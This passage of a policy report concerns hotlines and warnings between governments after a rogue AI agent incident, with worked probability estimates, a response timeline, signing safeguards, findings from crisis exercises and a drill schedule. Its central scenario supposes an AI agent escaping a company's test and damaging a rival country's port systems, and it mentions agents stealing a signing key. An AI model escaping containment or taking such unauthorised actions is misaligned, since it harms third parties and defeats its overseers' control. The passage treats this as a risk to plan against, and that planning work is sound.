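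Silence is stronger evidence when innocent governments usually manage to warn. If they warned 20 percent of the time, silence would raise the estimate to 63 percent; if they warned 90 percent of the time, it would raise it to 93 percent. A single failure to warn therefore looks more suspicious on a channel with an excellent record. Before treating silence as evidence, officials should ask whether the developer was likely to have noticed the incident and told its government.

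### From first detection to day three

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test and damages a port's computers in a rival country. With the same illustrative numbers, if everything works, the first three days might go like this.

| Time after detection | In the host state | In the harmed state | Estimate that the host state ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The developer detects the agent and cuts it off | Nobody has noticed anything | None yet |
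| 1 hour | The developer calls the government's duty officer | Nobody has noticed anything | None yet |
| 2 hours | The duty officer sends a first warning | The duty officer acknowledges it and calls the port | None yet |
| 6 hours | Engineers send the agent's account names | The port's engineers find the damage | 23%, instead of 60% |
| 24 hours | The leader denies ordering the act, and the company deposits hashes of its logs | Investigators compare the account names with their own records | 21% |
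| 48 hours | The company provides the logs, and an outside company verifies the shutdown | Investigators check the logs against the hashes | 2% |
| 72 hours | Engineers sign a joint statement of facts | Engineers sign the same statement | 2% |

A denial from the leader on the first day hardly changes the estimate, though the lack of one would be alarming. The schedule can also fail. *To the Point of Failure* (2022), a study of nuclear crisis communications by the Institute for Security and Technology, divides such failures into operational, adversarial, accidental and institutional ones.

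Officials may refuse to answer a hotline even when the equipment works. A commenter on *Call Me Maybe*, a forum post about hotlines, points out that when two countries are making a show of not talking, picking up the hotline would be "off-message". They recommend having many kinds of contact, so that some stay open during a quarrel. If nobody acknowledges a warning within minutes, the sender should repeat it through another channel, such as an embassy. Both systems should record the time of delivery, because even an unread warning could later help prove that the sender tried to give notice.

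A criminal or a third government could fake a warning, or a confession, to start a conflict. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an outsider would forge a convincing warning when the host state had sent none. The harmed government would then receive a warning in 28 percent of cases where the host state was guilty and 60 percent of cases where it was innocent. A warning would lower the government's estimate that the host state was guilty only to 41 percent, compared with 23 percent if forgery were impossible.

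Digital signatures are the usual protection. Each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key. The sender uses the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of the message, and the recipient uses the public key to check that nobody has altered the text. The signed text should include a serial number and the time, or an intruder could pass off a copy of an old warning as new.

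Governments should exchange public keys in person, as they did with the encryption tapes for the 1963 hotline. They should keep the secret keys on devices with no network connection and require two officers to use them, since OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in July 2026. Simple equipment would also help, because it gives an intruder fewer places to hide and is easier to inspect. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes the proposed CATALINK hotline as having "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible.

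A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. It does not prove that the message is true.

A developer that withholds facts can make its own government look guilty, because the government may pass on the incomplete account in good faith. In the example, a guilty government fails to provide logs and a verified shutdown 95 percent of the time, and an innocent one fails to do so 40 percent of the time. If this evidence does not arrive by the second day, the estimated probability that the government is guilty rises from 23 to about 42 percent. The government would limit the damage by saying which claims came from the developer.

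A developer may raise a false alarm by mistaking a harmless fault for an escape, and the recipient may disconnect a port unnecessarily. The sender should correct the error through the same channel, under the same reference number. A cynical government might send vague warnings every week so that it would have one on record before any attack. Recipients should therefore count a warning as evidence only if it identifies the affected systems or the accounts involved.

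### What exercises and experiments have found

RAND ran its exercise on rogue AI agents four times in 2025, with 50 participants, including current and former officials. Participants had two hours to respond to a scenario in which cyberattacks on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first half, nobody told them who was responsible.

Participants in RAND's exercises thought the right response depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had acted alone, they would need Beijing's help to lock down networks. They did not think they could do both. Participants in every run discussed steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted a way to tell an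 accident from an intentional attack, and a back channel to Beijing. But RAND did not give them a warning from a suspected government, so the exercises cannot show whether one would have changed their minds.

Uncertainty can make officials more cautious as well as push them towards war. In cyber crisis games described by The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that republishes policy reports, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. In the game about Russia, one security firm blamed Moscow with high confidence and another blamed activist hackers. RAND's participants, however, said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them more aggressive. These findings are compatible, because officials have reason to wait if they doubt who attacked them, but also to act if they fear another attack. A warning that the system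 has been stopped might therefore calm a crisis even if the recipient still suspects the sender.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a crisis game with 580 players, also suggests that false confidence can be more dangerous than doubt. Players who were overconfident about their own cyber weapons planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. In two simulations described by Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, the scholar Christopher Whyte found that military and policy professionals hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI had the authority to make decisions. That hesitation would give a warning time to arrive, though the AI in his simulations was on the players' own side.

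Officials may be less patient when people have died. Air Force Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes games in which a fictional country shot down an American aircraft. All three teams that lost airmen approved strikes on that country's forces, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have struck anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that lost airmen is 1 in 35. This suggests that officials will respond more calmly to a warning about a damaged database than to one about a hospital where patients have died.

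*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) surveyed American national security experts, who thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than one involving only human operators. An accused government that convinces its rival that "our AI did it" may therefore still face retaliation, so it should also explain how it stopped the system and what it will change.

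Members of the public may be more willing to blame the machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave 50 participants a story in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. But the story told them that the user's request was harmless, and a harmed government would not know that. Other results are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less when a human driver had also erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. It also cites a survey whose respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. A government could similarly accept that nobody ordered the harm and still demand compensation.

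Even an informative signal may have no effect on the recipient. In an earlier set of games that Quek published in 2016, players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts. But players who received the signal were no more likely to back down than those who received none. The worked example shows how officials should revise their estimates, but real officials may not revise them that way.

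Unofficial US–China dialogues could bring Chinese players into such research and test a warning with less political risk than an official exercise. The dialogue that included Tianjiao Jiang and other experts produced proposals for a military hotline but did not measure whether officials would believe a warning sent over it. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends including costly signals in table-top exercises with competitors as well as allies.

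None of these methods can show how often a real government that ordered an attack would send a false warning. Players also know that nobody will die and that their careers are safe. Most of the evidence is American. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* makes the same criticism of research on autonomous weapons. Its own survey in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China found that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Quek also cites a study in which a very senior group responded to costly signals much as the public did. These results are mildly reassuring, but neither study tested how Chinese leaders would respond to an American warning during a crisis.

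### A test schedule for the channel's staff

The channel's staff need to practise the steps where people are likely to fail, as well as test the equipment. The intervals and time limits below are suggestions.

| How often | Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Each side sends a signed test message | The other acknowledges it within 15 minutes |
| Every month | One side sends an unannounced technical question at night | An engineer replies within two hours, if only to say when an answer will follow |
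| Every three months | Supervisors send their own staff a forged warning and a copy of an old one | Staff reject both and check with the other side through a second channel |
| Every six months | Each government runs a drill with its developers, one of which withholds a fact | The duty officer labels the company's claims as unverified and sends a correction once the fact emerges |
| Every year | Both sides run a three-day exercise with leaders' staff, including a false alarm | They correct the alarm and agree on a joint statement within 72 hours |

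Every drill message should carry the word "exercise" inside the signed text, so that nobody can remove it and pass the message off as real. In the forgery test, supervisors should leave this label off the fake message they give their staff, but they must keep the message inside their own building, because sending it to a rival government would be a real forgery attack.

The drills with developers have a precedent in a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident, which the US government's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. More than 50 experts from governments and companies practised passing information to each other, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Organisers could learn more by repeating the incident with one fact changed. *Designing escalation criteria for international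 AI incident response* (2026) uses this method on paper, for example by varying the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data is available, to find when the recommended response changes.

Recipients also need practice in recognising serious warnings. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials faced criminals exploiting a fictional government-backed model. One of the main issues they discussed was when such attacks stop being routine and become a national crisis. A duty officer who has never considered this could file an urgent warning with the ordinary ones, as staff did in the Medicare case.

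Once a year, the two governments could also test whether officials believe the warnings. They could recruit 40 small teams, secretly telling 20 teams that they had ordered an attack and the other 20 that their AI system had escaped. Each team would decide whether and when to warn the victim and what evidence to provide. If the percentages in the worked example were right, about two of the guilty teams and ten of the innocent ones would send an early warning. Other officials, who did not know which teams were guilty, would read the messages and estimate the chance that each team had ordered the attack.

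The percentages would be rough with so few teams, but better than guesses. Girven, of RAND, reports a total of 52 runs of its nine AI crisis scenarios, so an exercise programme on this scale is feasible. The organisers should repeat the test with experienced players, because people who have already played the guilty side will be better at imitating an honest warning.
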